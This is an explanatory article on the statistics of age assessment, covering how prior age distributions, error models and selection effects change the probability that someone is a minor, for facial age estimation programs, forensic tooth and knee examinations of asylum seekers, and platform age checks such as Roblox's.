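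As with the result "18 or over", adding older adults lowers all these shares. In a population with 1,000 people at every age from 14 to 71, 87% of adults would pass with regula-000 and 88% with cvut-001. Minors would make up about 0.1% of those who pass with regula-000 and 0.8% with cvut-001. The ratio between the two programs is also larger here, because both pass nearly the same number of adults and the share of minors therefore depends almost entirely on how many minors each program passes.

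The same method would work for an estimate of 19, given the share of people at each true age who get that estimate. That share is the pass rate at a threshold of 18.5 minus the pass rate at 19.5. It can't be calculated from the pass rates at 25 and 28.

### Sex, region of birth and photo quality

Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. Among 17-year-olds in the application photographs, cvut-001 estimates an age of 25 or over for 46% (±5 percentage points) of women born in East Africa and 3% of men born in Eastern Europe. With regula-000, the figures are 7% and 0%. These rates come from small groups, and a measured 0% doesn't mean the program never makes that mistake.

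Most programs pass more girls than boys. For ages 14 to 17, yoti-001 passes 9.0% of girls and 1.2% of boys at a mark of 25. But neurotechnology-000 passes more boys (25%) than girls (18%), so you can't apply one program's correction to another.

Such differences change the likelihood. Suppose, as a constructed example, that a program's estimates are on average 1 year too high for women and 1 year too low for men, with a standard deviation of 3 years for each sex. In the even population, with as many women as men at every age, the probability of being under 18 at an estimate of 19.0 is 47% for a woman and 25% for a man. An analyst who ignored sex would get 36% for everyone with this estimate. That is correct for the group as a whole, but about 11 percentage points too low for women and too high for men.

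The error rates also depend on the photographs. The border photographs often show people with their heads turned or their faces badly lit. yoti-003 puts 20% of girls aged 14 to 17 at 25 or over on the border photographs, compared with 6% on the application photographs, and the rate for boys rises from 0.8% to 7.7%. For regula-000, the girls' rate rises from 1.2% to 3.9%. A few programs, including unissey-001, put fewer minors at 25 or over on the border photographs. Hanaoka and colleagues haven't analysed in detail which faults in a photograph cause the errors, though they found that glasses increased the error for four of the six programs in the first report.

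Developers can choose which of these figures to advertise. In the Biometric Update trade-press article *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, Robin Tombs of the UK company Yoti cites an MAE of 1.71 years for its program yoti-004. That figure comes from NIST and is for high-resolution mugshots of white men aged 18 to 30. Tombs argues that mugshots are the closest of NIST's photographs to phone selfies.

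For comparison, the company's earlier program, yoti-003, had an MAE of 2.3 years for all men of those ages in mugshots, 3.1 for women in mugshots and 3.9 for women in border photographs. A newer program may well be more accurate for all these groups, but the older one's error was much larger for women at the border than for men in mugshots. Hanaoka and colleagues had also declined to use the race labels on the mugshots because they considered the labels unreliable. Most importantly, the 1.71 years describes only adults, and the probability of being under 18 also depends on the errors for minors.

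Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that a program from Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate for Challenge-25 in May 2026, at 1.7% with a margin of 1 percentage point. The article doesn't give the ages of the people the rate was measured on. Without those ages, the rate can't be used as a likelihood, because pass rates rise steeply between 14 and 17.

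### Can more photographs of the same person help?

Hanaoka and colleagues ran the programs on 1,991 self-portraits by the American artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. Although he uses the same pose throughout, the estimates for consecutive days differed by between 1.0 and 3.1 years on average, depending on the program. Changes in his hair, his clothes and the light probably account for much of this. Estimates varied similarly between frames of a one-minute video of another man, even while he sat almost still.

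The six programs in the first report also nearly always overestimated Kalina's age, often by about five years, and this error lasted the whole period. Hanaoka and colleagues don't know why. Some people look old for their age, and the programs may be picking up the same features that human observers do, or something in the pictures outside the face.

We can write the estimate from one photograph as

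E = A + b + n

where b is the error specific to the person, which is the same in every photograph, and n is the error specific to the photograph. If the two are independent and the photograph errors are independent of each other, the average of k estimates has an error with standard deviation

√(SD of b² + SD of n² / k)

Averaging several photographs of the same person reduces only the photograph error. Suppose the constructed error of 3 years combines a personal error of 2.5 years and a photograph error of 1.66 years (2.5² + 1.66² is about 9). Averaging ten photographs then reduces the total error from 3 years to 2.55, and more photographs cannot bring it below 2.5.

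If the age estimates from ten photographs of a person average 19.0, the probability that the person is under 18 is 34% in the even population, almost the same as for one photograph. Treating the ten errors as fully independent would give a standard deviation of 0.95 years and a probability of 15%.

Averaging helps when the photograph errors are large. In its 2014 evaluation, NIST found that giving programs four mugshots of the same person, all taken within a year, lowered the MAE by about one year compared with a single mugshot. If there had been no personal error, four photographs would have halved the MAE. The best program at that time had an MAE of 4.3 years on visa photographs, so halving it would have cut more than two years. Comparing mugshots with visa photographs is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the error was personal.

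A photograph taken at a known age can reveal some of the personal error. If a program estimates 17 from a picture of someone who was 14, it may also overestimate the same person's age in a later picture. Hanaoka tested programs that received both the earlier picture and the new one. The MAE of idemia-001 fell from 3.0 to 2.0 years, and that of yoti-002 from 3.0 to 2.6. This has limited practical use, because anyone who knows how old a person was on a given day, and is sure that both pictures show the same person, can calculate the current age from the dates. In the slides, developers who want to offer this function are asked to describe a real use case for it.

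A minor is more likely to pass if a service lets people retake the photograph until they succeed. With the constructed errors above, a person aged exactly 17.5 has a 0.6% chance of an estimate of 25 or over from one photograph, and about a 3.3% chance of at least one such estimate from ten. Calculating the probability that someone is a minor after several attempts must therefore use the likelihood of passing *at least once*, which is higher than the pass rate for a single photograph.

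### Programs trained on apparent age

A program that has learned to predict apparent age can be wrong about true age for two reasons. The person may look older or younger than they are, and the program may misjudge how old they look:

estimate − true age = (apparent age − true age) + (estimate − apparent age)

If the two errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 3 years (a figure chosen for illustration), their variances add, and the combined standard deviation is √(9 + 9), or about 4.2 years. A test against human guesses measures only the second error, so it would give 3 years.

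At an estimate of 19.0, using an error of 3 years instead of 4.2 hardly matters. In the even population, the probability of being under 18 is 35% with the smaller error and 36% with the larger. At an estimate of 25.0, it is 1.0% with the smaller error and 5.4% with the larger. The larger error also raises the share of people aged 17.5 who get an estimate of 25 or over from 0.6% to 3.9%.

The two errors may not be independent. If a program exaggerates the features that make someone look old, it will tend to overestimate the apparent age of people who already look older than they are. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the total error would be 5.2 years. If the program instead detects signs of true age that human observers miss, the errors partly cancel, and with a correlation of −0.5 the total error would be 3 years.

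NIST compares every estimate with the true age, so its figures include both errors, whatever labels the developer used for training. An analyst who starts from NIST's figures shouldn't add a further allowance for people who look older or younger than they are.

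## How can the age distribution be found when true ages are unknown?

Services and authorities run age checks because they don't know people's ages, so they rarely have a ready-made prior. But they have the estimates for everyone they have checked. If they also know the forward error model, they can infer the distribution of true ages from those estimates.

### Counting the estimates is not enough

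Counting the estimates below 18 can misstate the share of minors. Errors push people across the limit in both directions, and more of them cross from whichever side has more people close to 18. On the constructed teen-heavy service, 70% of users are minors, but only 57% of the estimates are below 18. At the constructed adult venue, 5% of visitors are minors, but 9% of the estimates are below 18.

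In general, the distribution of estimates is the prior blurred by the forward error model:

h(e) = ∫ f(e | a) g(a) da

As before, g(a) is the prior and f(e | a) is the likelihood, while h(e) is the share of people per year of estimated age. We can observe h and may know f from tests, so we need to find a g that produces the observed h.

The mean and spread of the true ages are easy to recover from the estimates. Under the constructed error model, the estimates have the same mean as the true ages, and their variance is larger by 9. The constructed clientele, with a mean age of 30 and a standard deviation of 8 years, would produce estimates with a mean of 30 and a variance of 73. Subtracting 9 gives the variance of the true ages, 64, which corresponds to the standard deviation of 8. If the true ages follow a bell curve, the mean and variance fully determine their distribution.

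Researchers who study skeletons face the same problem. *Semiparametric method for estimating paleodemographic profiles from age indicator data* (Müller, Love and Hoppa, 2002) shows that they must estimate the population's age distribution before any individual's age, because Bayes' rule uses that distribution as the prior.

### Recovering the ages step by step

One way to reverse the blur is to guess a prior and let the estimates correct it:

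1. Choose a starting prior that gives every possible age some weight.
2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior for each person from their estimate.
3. Average the posteriors of all the people. The average is the new prior.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prior stops changing.

This method, the iterated age–length key, comes from fisheries, and Konigsberg and Frankenberg adapted it for skeletons. It is an example of the expectation–maximisation algorithm.

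In the group of 1,000 people aged exactly 16 or exactly 20, a 16-year-old has a 25% chance of an estimate of 18 or over, and a 20-year-old has a 75% chance. Suppose we know that 350 people got an estimate of 18 or over and 650 got a lower one, but we don't know how many are 16. We start by assuming that half are.

With that prior, someone with an estimate of 18 or over has a 25% probability of being 16, and someone with a lower estimate has a 75% probability. The average over all 1,000 people is

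(350 × 25% + 650 × 75%) / 1,000 = 57.5%

and this becomes the prior for the second round.

| Round (constructed) | Assumed share aged 16 | Probability of 16 if estimate is 18 or over | Probability of 16 if estimate is under 18 | New share aged 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 25% | 75% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 31% | 80% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 36% | 84% | 67.1% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 40% | 86% | 70.0% |
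| 10 | 76.8% | 53% | 91% | 77.4% |

After 20 rounds, the share is within half a percentage point of the true figure of 80%. Stopping after the first round would give an answer still close to the starting guess. The starting prior has to give a nonzero probability to every age that might be present, because an age that starts at zero stays at zero in every round.

With only two ages, we could have solved an equation instead. If p is the share aged 16, then 0.25p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.35, so p = 0.8. If the share who get an estimate of 18 or over (0.35 here) changes by 1 percentage point, p changes by 2 points. In a sample of 1,000, chance alone gives that share a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the standard deviation of p is about 3 points.

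### Different populations can produce nearly the same estimates

The uncertainty is much worse when people of similar ages are mixed together. Compare two constructed populations:

- 80% are aged exactly 17.5 and 20% are exactly 20.
- 20% are aged exactly 16 and 80% are exactly 18.5.

Two populations can both have a mean age of 18 and a standard deviation of 1 year, even though minors make up 80% of one and 20% of the other. When age estimates have an error of 3 years, the two distributions of estimates are almost identical. The shares of estimates below any cut-off differ by at most 0.7 percentage points, which is less than the chance variation in a sample of 1,000. Yet an estimate of 19.0 means a 79% probability of being a minor in the first population and 13% in the second.

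Real populations rarely consist of two exact ages, and the usual remedy is to rule out such odd distributions in advance. Müller and colleagues assume that the ages follow a formula with a few unknown parameters. This makes the result more stable, but wrong if the real ages don't fit the formula. The iterative method has no such protection when it allows many ages, and after many rounds it tends to concentrate people at a few ages to match chance variation in the data.

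### Teeth and knees in Sweden

So far the error model has been known. In *Error rates for unvalidated medical age assessment procedures*, Mostad and Tamsen (2018) tried to recover an age distribution without knowing the error model. In 2014 and 2015, Sweden received more than 240,000 asylum applications, over 40,000 of them from people classed as unaccompanied minors. The authorities often didn't believe applicants who said they were under 18. The government asked the national board of forensic medicine (RMV) to set up medical age assessments.

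RMV took an MRI scan of the knee and an X-ray of the wisdom teeth. It classified a male as an adult if *either* the knee or a wisdom tooth was fully mature. Two radiologists had to agree that a knee was mature, and two dentists had to agree about the teeth. Nobody had published a test of the whole procedure on people of known age.

RMV tested 9,280 males in 2017. Mostad and Tamsen knew how many of them had each combination of results, but not their true ages. The table gives the number of people with each combination, with the estimated share of minors in brackets.

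| | Knee mature | Knee immature | No knee result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teeth mature | 4,176 (1%) | 348 (24%) | 187 (2%) |
| Teeth immature | 1,735 (19%) | 1,087 (63%) | 83 (28%) |
| No tooth result | 1,364 (5%) | 237 (48%) | 63 (7%) |

For the forward model, Mostad and Tamsen assumed that the chance of a mature knee rises with age along an S-shaped curve:

P(mature | age a) = Φ((a − c) / s)

Half of males have a mature knee at age c, and s determines how gradually that proportion rises with age. Estimates from published studies were about 18.5 years for c and 1.4 years for s. For teeth, they were 19.5 and 1.6 years. Because the studies gave different values, Mostad and Tamsen treated these numbers as uncertain too.

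The prior for the population put about 35% of the males below 18. It included 100 possible ages between 15 and 30, and the share at each age could move far from its starting value.

A computer simulation then repeated three steps a million times. It drew possible ages for the tested males, then a new error model that fitted those ages, then a new age distribution based on the same ages. This resembles the iterative method, but random draws replace the averages, and the error model changes along with the prior. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain the results are.

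The estimated share of minors fell from 35% to about 15%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 34%. The knee results best show why. Under the starting model's central figures, about 55% of readable knees should have been mature, but RMV found 81%. The simulation accounted for the difference partly by making the population older and partly by lowering the age at which half of knees are mature from 18.5 to 18.1.

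About 33% of the minors were classified as adults (interval 6% to 61%), and about 7% of the adults were classified as minors (interval 2% to 14%). Only about 7% of the people classified as adults were minors, because adults greatly outnumbered minors among the people tested.

On average over the simulation, an estimated 550 of 1,380 minors were classified as adults, which is 40% rather than 33%. The 33% is the average of the draws' error rates, so a draw with few minors counts as much as one with many. The 40% is higher because draws with more minors tended to have higher error rates.

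### Why the range is so wide

The S-shaped curve depends only on the difference between a person's age and c. If knees and teeth both mature a year earlier than assumed and everyone tested is a year younger, the expected numbers in the table stay the same, but more of the people tested are under 18. Doing more tests of this kind, however many, would not show which explanation is correct.

The same thing can happen with face analysis. The camera that makes everyone in the even population look a year older produces the same estimates as an accurate camera would in a population with ages from 14 up to 31. At an estimate of 19.0, the probability of being under 18 is 47% with the first camera and 34% with the accurate one.

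In Sweden, only outside evidence about when knees and teeth mature could show the age distribution, and that evidence was inconsistent. Across the four sources on wisdom teeth, the age at which half of males have mature ones ranged from 18.6 to 20.9 years. In one source, all 1,200 people aged 20 to 25 had mature wisdom teeth, while in another, 9.4% of 381 people aged 25 did not.

Mostad and Tamsen tested how much this matters by changing the assumed ages of maturity. In the main model, 19% of males with a mature knee and immature teeth are minors. Assuming both ages of maturity are a year lower raises this to 41%, and assuming both are a year higher reduces it to 7%.

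The *gap* between the ages at which knees and teeth mature is much more certain. Moving everyone's age up or down doesn't change the gap, so it can be estimated from the counts. Five times as many males had a mature knee with immature teeth as the reverse, so knees must mature earlier on average. The estimated gap is about 1.4 years (interval 0.85 to 1.9). That order contradicted RMV's earlier statements that knees generally mature later.

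The intervals leave out some sources of error. The model assumes that a male whose knee matures early for his age is no more likely than others to have teeth that mature early. The later German data in *Mathematically optimal decisions in forensic age assessment* suggest that any such link is weak, with an estimated correlation of 0.1. Mostad and Tamsen also did not adjust for differences in background between the asylum seekers and the people in the reference studies. They call for a test in which the same assessors apply the same procedure to volunteers of known age, which would measure the error model directly and remove most of the ambiguity.

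### Learning from 1,000 cases

*Mathematically optimal decisions in forensic age assessment* simulates an easier case, in which the error model is known and only the prior is wrong. The true ages of a group of males follow a bell curve with a mean of 17.5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5, so about 37% are adults. The caseworkers start with a triangular prior under which 90% of the group are adults.

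The researchers simulated knee and tooth results for 1,000 males from this group, then looked for the mixture of their twelve example priors that best fit the results. None of the twelve was the true distribution, but a mixture could come close. The table gives the published odds of *adulthood* for two findings.

| Prior | Knee one stage short of mature, tooth mature | Knee and tooth mature | Probability of being a minor, both mature |
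|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prior | 2.23 | 4.31 | 19% |
| Learned from 1,000 cases | 0.39 | 0.73 | 58% |
| True distribution | 0.45 | 0.86 | 54% |

With the bad prior, caseworkers would have treated a male whose findings were both mature as a probable adult, although he is slightly more likely to be a minor. After 1,000 cases, the learned prior gives nearly the right answer. The starting odds of 4.31 are among the published odds that look too low, so the starting error was probably larger than the table shows.

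The result is encouraging, but the simulation used the same error model to create the findings and to interpret them. An authority with the wrong error model would learn the wrong prior, and more cases would only make it more confident in that prior.

### When appearance decides who is checked

A prior describes the people who reach the check, who may be an unusual group. In a preprint of the Swedish study, *Error Rates for Unvalidated Medical Age Assessment Procedures* (2018), Mostad and Tamsen explain that the authorities offered the test only to people who had not made a plausible case that they were under 18. Anyone who refused would most likely have been treated as an adult. The estimate of 15% minors therefore applies to the people tested, and the share among all young asylum seekers could be quite different.

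Selection causes a further problem if it depends on how people look, because appearance also affects the estimate. The correct calculation is

P(A | E, sent) ∝ P(A) × P(sent | A) × P(E | A, sent)

where "sent" means that staff sent the person for a check. The first two factors together give the age distribution of the people who are sent. The last factor is the forward error model *for those people*, which can differ from the error model for everyone of the same age.

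In a constructed example, door staff screen the even population and send people to the face-analysis program only if they look under 20. The age people appear to be differs from their true age with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. The program's estimates include this same error plus an independent photograph error with a standard deviation of 1.66 years, so the total is still 3 years. About 88% of 17-year-olds are sent, and their average estimate is 16.5. Only 21% of 22-year-olds are sent, but these are the ones who look young for their age, so their average estimate is 18.6. The program is unchanged, but it now underestimates the age of the 22-year-olds sent to it by more than three years on average.

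For someone whom the staff send and who then gets an estimate of 19.0, the probability of being under 18 depends on how the analyst handles the selection:

| Calculation (constructed) | Under 18 given 19.0 |
|---|---|
| Ignore the selection | 35% |
| Use the ages of the people sent and their own error model | 44% |
| Use the ages of the people sent and the ordinary error model | 55% |

The correct answer is 44%. The analyst gets 55% by counting appearance twice, first changing the prior because the person looks young and then treating the estimate as independent evidence. The double counting would be weaker if the program and the staff noticed different things.

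Mostad and Tamsen advise basing a person's prior on everything known about them except the age indicators. For a face-analysis program, that would exclude the impression the person's face made on the staff. Following this advice in the constructed example gives 35%. It discards some information but avoids the double counting. To get the correct 44%, someone would have to measure the program's errors on people whom staff had sent.

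Selecting people by behaviour can also change the error model. The games platform Roblox requires an age check before users can chat. It asks for another check if someone's behaviour suggests that they are much older or younger than their recorded age (Roblox, *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age*, 2026). Many of the people selected this way could be those whose age the program misjudged from their faces the first time, and it may well repeat the mistake with a new photograph. An identity document would be better evidence in such cases.

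### Does it help to ask people their age?

The weight of a stated age as evidence depends on how often people of each age would state it. On the constructed teen-heavy service, an estimate of 19.0 gives odds of 3.1 to 1 that the user is a minor. Suppose the user also claims to be 18 or over. If 98% of adults and 50% of minors make that claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.98, or 0.51, and the probability that the user is a minor falls from 75% to 61%. If 90% of minors make the claim, it falls only to 74%.

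Minors have a reason to overstate their age when a service is closed to them, so a claim to be an adult is weak evidence there. Admitting to being under 18 is far stronger evidence. With the first set of figures, 50% of minors and 2% of adults would say they are under 18, which raises the probability that the person is a minor to 99%. In an asylum case, however, adults may have a reason to understate their age, because minors receive extra protection.

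Multiplying by this likelihood ratio assumes that minors who lie get the same estimates as minors of the same age who don't. That may be false, because a 17-year-old who looks 20 has a better chance of getting away with lying and may be more willing to try.

### What online platforms have published

According to Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), 45% of its daily users had completed an age check by the end of January. Of those, 35% were under 13, 38% were 13 to 17 and 27% were 18 or older. The company says this was a younger group than users' own statements had suggested. However, the share aged 13 or over was 65%, close to the two-thirds of daily users that Roblox (2025) reported on an earnings call before the worldwide checks. Any larger change must have been in the age breakdown of users 13 or over, or have been hidden by differences between the checked users and everyone else.

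Roblox's *Q2 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026) gives the same three percentages for the last week of June, when 57% of daily users had completed a check. That doesn't show that the remaining users have the same age distribution as the checked users. The number of checked users rose only from about 65 million to about 70 million, because total daily users fell from 144 million to 123 million.

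According to the letter, 60% of users under 18 had completed a check, compared with 57% of all users. If both rates are right, minors made up about 69% of daily users, rather than the 73% found among those checked. The 60% must rely on an estimate of how many unchecked users are minors. The age mix also varies by country. About a third of checked users in the United States were adults, compared with 27% worldwide.

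These figures rule out a prior in which nearly everyone is an adult, but they are too coarse to give a probability for an estimate of 19 because they put all adults into one group. The next table uses the published shares and the constructed error of 3 years, with the youngest group spread evenly over ages 5 up to 13 and the middle group spread evenly over ages 13 up to 18.

| Assumed ages of the adults | Under 18 given 19.0 |
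|---|---|
| 18 up to 25 | 54% |
| 18 up to 30 | 66% |
| 18 up to 40 | 78% |

In August 2026, US senators Hawley and Durbin (2026, *Letter to Roblox*) asked the company for more detailed figures on its users, by single year of age from 5 to 17 and in bands starting with 18–22 and 23–27 for adults. User numbers at that level of detail would remove much of the uncertainty in the table.

Even single-year figures would not be true ages, since Roblox accepts facial age estimation as well as identity documents. Biometric Update's *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts* (2026) quotes the company's claim of an MAE within 1.4 years for users under 18. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.75 years. With errors of that size at all ages, a hypothetical teen-heavy service whose users are 70% minors would record only 62% as minors. Roblox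 lets parents correct a child's age and users recorded as adults redo the check once, which fixes some errors, but only for people who ask.

The person who passed the age check may not be the one using the account. In its response to the UK regulator Ofcom, Roblox acknowledges that people can use someone else's account or share devices with siblings and adults. If a 12-year-old plays on a 19-year-old brother's account, the child may be counted as an adult in the figures.

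A platform could best help recover the true age distribution by publishing how many people received each age estimate, before any sorting into age groups, along with the program's error rates at each true age. Those numbers would describe only that platform's users in that period. Another service would need its own numbers, and so would a second check given only to users whose behaviour looked suspicious.

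## Which prior should be used for one particular person?

A prior describes a group, and every person belongs to many groups. Someone sent for a dental X-ray may be a young man, an asylum seeker from a particular country and a pupil whose teacher thinks he is 16. The mix of ages differs between these groups, so the same X-ray gives a different probability of being under 18 in each. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which group to use. Researchers have proposed several answers, and some use one without discussing the choice.

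### The ages in the study sample

The simplest choice is the mix of ages in the study that tested the method. Balla, Nagarakanti and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Demirjian's third molar maturation stages G, G1, and H*, examined the lower left wisdom tooth on X-rays of 599 South Indians aged 14 to 21. At stage H, the last stage, the tips of the roots have closed. Of the 120 adult males, 102 had reached stage H (85%), and so had 24 of the 160 male minors (15%). The likelihood ratio in favour of adulthood is therefore 85 / 15, or 5.67. Balla and colleagues start from a 41.4% probability that a male is an adult:

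posterior odds of adulthood = 0.414 / 0.586 × 5.67 ≈ 4.0

Odds of 4 correspond to a probability of 80%, which leaves a 20% probability of being a minor.

According to Balla and colleagues, 41.4% is the share of adults among the males in their sample. But their tables list 120 adults among 280 males, which is 42.9% and would raise the result to 81%. The gap is wider for females. The stated share of adults is 39.0%, while the tables give 160 out of 319, or 50.2%. With the share from the tables, a female at stage H would have a 90% probability of being an adult instead of the published 85%. (Dividing 116 by 280 gives 41.4%, and 116 is the number of adult males at stage G or above, so the male figure may be a slip. That doesn't explain the female figure.)

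An advantage of this prior is that nobody has to guess it. Of the 126 males at stage H, 102 (81%) were adults, and that percentage would be a good estimate for another male patient at stage H from the same clinics. But the X-rays came from orthodontic clinics, and the sample has exactly 40 males at each age from 14 to 17, then fewer at each later age, down to 19 at age 21. These numbers depend on which X-rays the researchers collected, and there is no reason to expect the same mix of ages among asylum seekers or defendants.

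If the age distributions among minors and among adults stayed the same, a likelihood ratio of 5.67 would raise a 15% prior probability of adulthood to 50%, and an 85% prior to 97%. Balla and colleagues warn that their probabilities may not apply to populations with a different age structure.

A sample with many adults makes a method look better at confirming adulthood. Caggiano, Scelza and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the 18-Year Threshold with Third Molars Radiographs in the Southern Italy Population*, report a 97.4% probability of adulthood when all four wisdom teeth have reached stage H. Their test correctly identified 61.6% of the adults, 93.2% of the minors and 67.6% of the whole sample. These figures imply that about 81% of the 460 patients were adults. If 41.4% had been adults, the same test result would give a probability of about 86%. Most of the gap between the Italian 97%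 and the Indian 80% therefore comes from the ages of the patients.

Such figures can become part of official procedures. *An Effective Model for Estimating Age in Unaccompanied Minors under the Italian Legal System* proposes a procedure based on an index of how open the roots of the wisdom tooth still are. The procedure assigns a 96% probability of adulthood to an index below 0.08, 60% to an index between 0.08 and 0.15, and 16% to an index above that. The same three percentages cannot be right both for a group of mostly 16-year-olds and for a group of mostly 20-year-olds.

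### A flat prior

A flat prior over a stated age range is the same for every applicant and doesn't depend on whom a researcher X-rayed. Heldring, Rezaie and colleagues chose one in *A probability model for estimating age in young individuals relative to key legal thresholds* (2024) because they wanted a result "without any subjective influence". Their Swedish model is based on about 27,000 people from 34 studies and covers wisdom teeth, the hand and wrist, the knee and the collarbone. They first estimated how likely each stage of development is at each age, then applied Bayes' rule with the flat prior.

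Someone still has to choose the range. For wisdom teeth, Heldring and colleagues use ages 7 to 21, where 21 is the age by which half of people have reached stage H. They say this upper limit is meant to avoid a higher risk of identifying children as adults. Protecting children is a good reason, but it puts a judgement about which mistakes are worse into the prior.

Other body parts have different ranges, so examinations of two body parts of the same person can start from different assumptions about their age. The table applies three of the Swedish ranges to the constructed estimate of 19.0, with the usual error of 3 years. The last row uses the range of 16 to 26 from the earlier study that Konigsberg and colleagues criticised.

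| Flat prior | Body part | Under 18 before the estimate | Under 18 given 19.0 (constructed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 21 | Wisdom tooth | 79% | 49% |
| 15 to 21 | Knee | 50% | 42% |
| 10 to 32 | Collarbone, men | 36% | 37% |
| 16 to 26 | Range from the earlier study | 20% | 25% |

Most of the difference between the wisdom-tooth and collarbone rows comes from the upper limit, because children under 10 almost never get an estimate of 19.

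Heldring and colleagues tested their model on people of known age whose data they had not used to build it. For wisdom teeth, the share of people under 18 at each stage almost exactly matched the model's probabilities, which is good evidence that the model describes how teeth develop. But that share also depends on the ages in the test sample, so the match can't show that a flat prior suits the people whom Swedish authorities send for assessment. The match at the 18-year limit was poorer for the collarbone, perhaps partly because 400 of the 450 people in that test came from a collection with nobody under 17.

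A flat prior is useful even if it is unrealistic. Inside its range, the resulting curve has the same shape as the likelihood, so a court or caseworker can multiply it by a prior of their own. This is possible with the dashboard that Swedish forensic pathologists use, because it gives a probability for each year of age as well as for the legal limits. But the method doesn't work for ages outside the range. If the wisdom-tooth prior stops at 21, the probability of being 22 is zero, and no later information can raise it.

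### A prior for people whose age is in doubt

A flat prior may include many people whom no authority would send for an age assessment, so Sironi and colleagues built a prior for the people an authority is likely to refer. They reasoned that most of these people would be close to 18, and that more would be over 18 than under, because adults can benefit from claiming to be minors.

The prior is a lopsided bell curve that rises steeply around 15 and has a long tail towards older ages, with about 29% of it below 18. For a man with a partly fused collarbone, the probability of adulthood rises from 71% to 88%. If the growing end of the bone has begun to harden but hasn't yet fused, the probability falls to 19%. With the constructed age estimate of 19.0 instead of collarbone evidence, this prior gives a 34% probability of being a minor.

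The reasoning about who gets referred is plausible, but Sironi and colleagues had no data on these people's true ages. The assumption that adults outnumber minors also counts against every applicant before anyone has examined them. Sironi and colleagues reply that a prior is "essential but natural information", and their software lets the user change its shape or pick another from a list. This makes the assumption visible but doesn't show which shape is right.

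Konigsberg and colleagues point out that the ages of referred people are difficult to use because nobody knows them. They therefore centred their prior on the legal limit. This makes the prior odds even, so the posterior odds equal the *Bayes factor*, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. This lets an expert report the strength of the evidence without first taking a position on whether the person is probably an adult.

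After choosing the centre of the prior, we still have to choose its width. One of their examples is a 12-year-old boy whose second molar root is three-quarters formed, assessed against a legal age limit of 10. The three priors below are all centred on 10, and the range given for each covers nearly everybody.

| Range of the prior | Standard deviation | Odds of being over 10 | Probability of being over 10 |
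|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | 0.54 years | 4.8 | 83% |
| 7 to 13 | 0.81 years | 8.6 | 90% |
| 5 to 15 | 1.34 years | 18.3 | 95% |

The rows use different priors for the same boy and the same teeth. Only an unreasonably wide prior gave odds well above even, so Konigsberg and colleagues concluded that these teeth alone are of limited use for deciding whether a child has reached the age of criminal responsibility, but can still support other evidence.

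*Status of Mandibular Third Molar Development as Evidence in Legal Age Threshold Cases* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, used the widest of these priors, which extends five years to each side of the limit of 18. With that prior, the constructed estimate of 19.0 gives a 44.6% probability of being a minor, so the Bayes factor in favour of adulthood is 0.554 / 0.446, or 1.24.

Suppose a court accepts a Bayes factor of 1.24 as the strength of the evidence and multiplies it by its own prior odds. At the constructed adult venue, the prior odds of adulthood are 19 to 1, so the court would get a 4% probability that the person is a minor, when the correct figure is 11%. On the teen-heavy service it would get 65% instead of 75%. Both results are wrong even though the court used the right share of minors, because the Bayes factor assumes that ages cluster around 18, which is not true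 of either population.

### A prior chosen for the case

In *Mathematically optimal decisions in forensic age assessment*, the caseworker picks a prior from a prepared list. Mostad, Schmeling and Tamsen suggest grouping people by the reason for the assessment and by their background, such as country of origin for refugees. Experience with each group would determine its prior. The caseworker could then adjust it, for instance if a document proves that the person is at least 16.

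Their argument for this is that medical evidence about age is often weak. Under the guidelines, everyone has a right to an individual assessment, and an assessment based only on a knee and a tooth leaves out most of what the authority knows about the person. If that knowledge matters, it has to enter the calculation, and with a written list a lawyer can at least see which prior the caseworker chose.

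One objection to grouping people by country is that it judges a person by the ages of others from the same place. The effect can be large. In a hypothetical example, an authority receives equal numbers of people from two countries. True ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 years in both groups, but 30% of the people from the first country are adults, compared with 70% from the second. The authority uses the face-analysis program with an error of 3 years and treats a person as an adult if the probability that they are one is above 50%.

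| Prior (constructed) | Under 18 given 19.0, first country | Under 18 given 19.0, second country | 17-year-olds treated as adults, first country | 17-year-olds treated as adults, second country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each country | 60% | 27% | 13% | 68% |
| The same for everyone | 42% | 42% | 37% | 37% |

A separate prior for each country gives correct probabilities. For example, 60% of people from the first country with an estimate of 19 really are minors. But a 17-year-old from the second country is five times as likely to be treated as an adult as a 17-year-old from the first, although the program is equally accurate for both. Using the same prior for everyone removes that difference, but it gives everyone with an estimate of 19 a 42% probability of being a minor, which is 18 percentage points too low for people from the first country and 15 points too high for people from the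 second.

No prior can satisfy both demands, because the two groups differ in age. Supporters of group priors can argue that these priors lead to fewer mistakes overall. A 17-year-old from the second country can reply that the extra risk comes entirely from other people's ages. The objection is stronger if the authority bases its prior for a country on its own earlier decisions. If officials had too readily judged people from one country to be adults, the prior would repeat the mistake. Learning the prior from the recorded tooth and knee findings, as Mostad and colleagues propose, avoids that problem, provided the error model is right.

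If teeth and bones developed at different speeds in different places, the likelihood would also need correcting for country of origin. Heldring and colleagues think that origin may not matter much, and that some reported differences probably come from the ages of the people studied. They add that poverty may slow skeletal development, making poorer people look younger than they are.

*Local Standards vs. Informative Priors in Applied Forensic Anthropology* (Konigsberg, 2004) estimated ages at death for 232 people killed in the Korean War, using a joint at the front of the pelvis. The choice of reference skeletons made little practical difference, whether they came from the war dead, American collections or the Balkans. But a badly chosen prior could have "drastic effects". Origin has a larger effect on the likelihood for faces, since the pass rates NIST measured for 17-year-olds differ widely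 between regions of birth.

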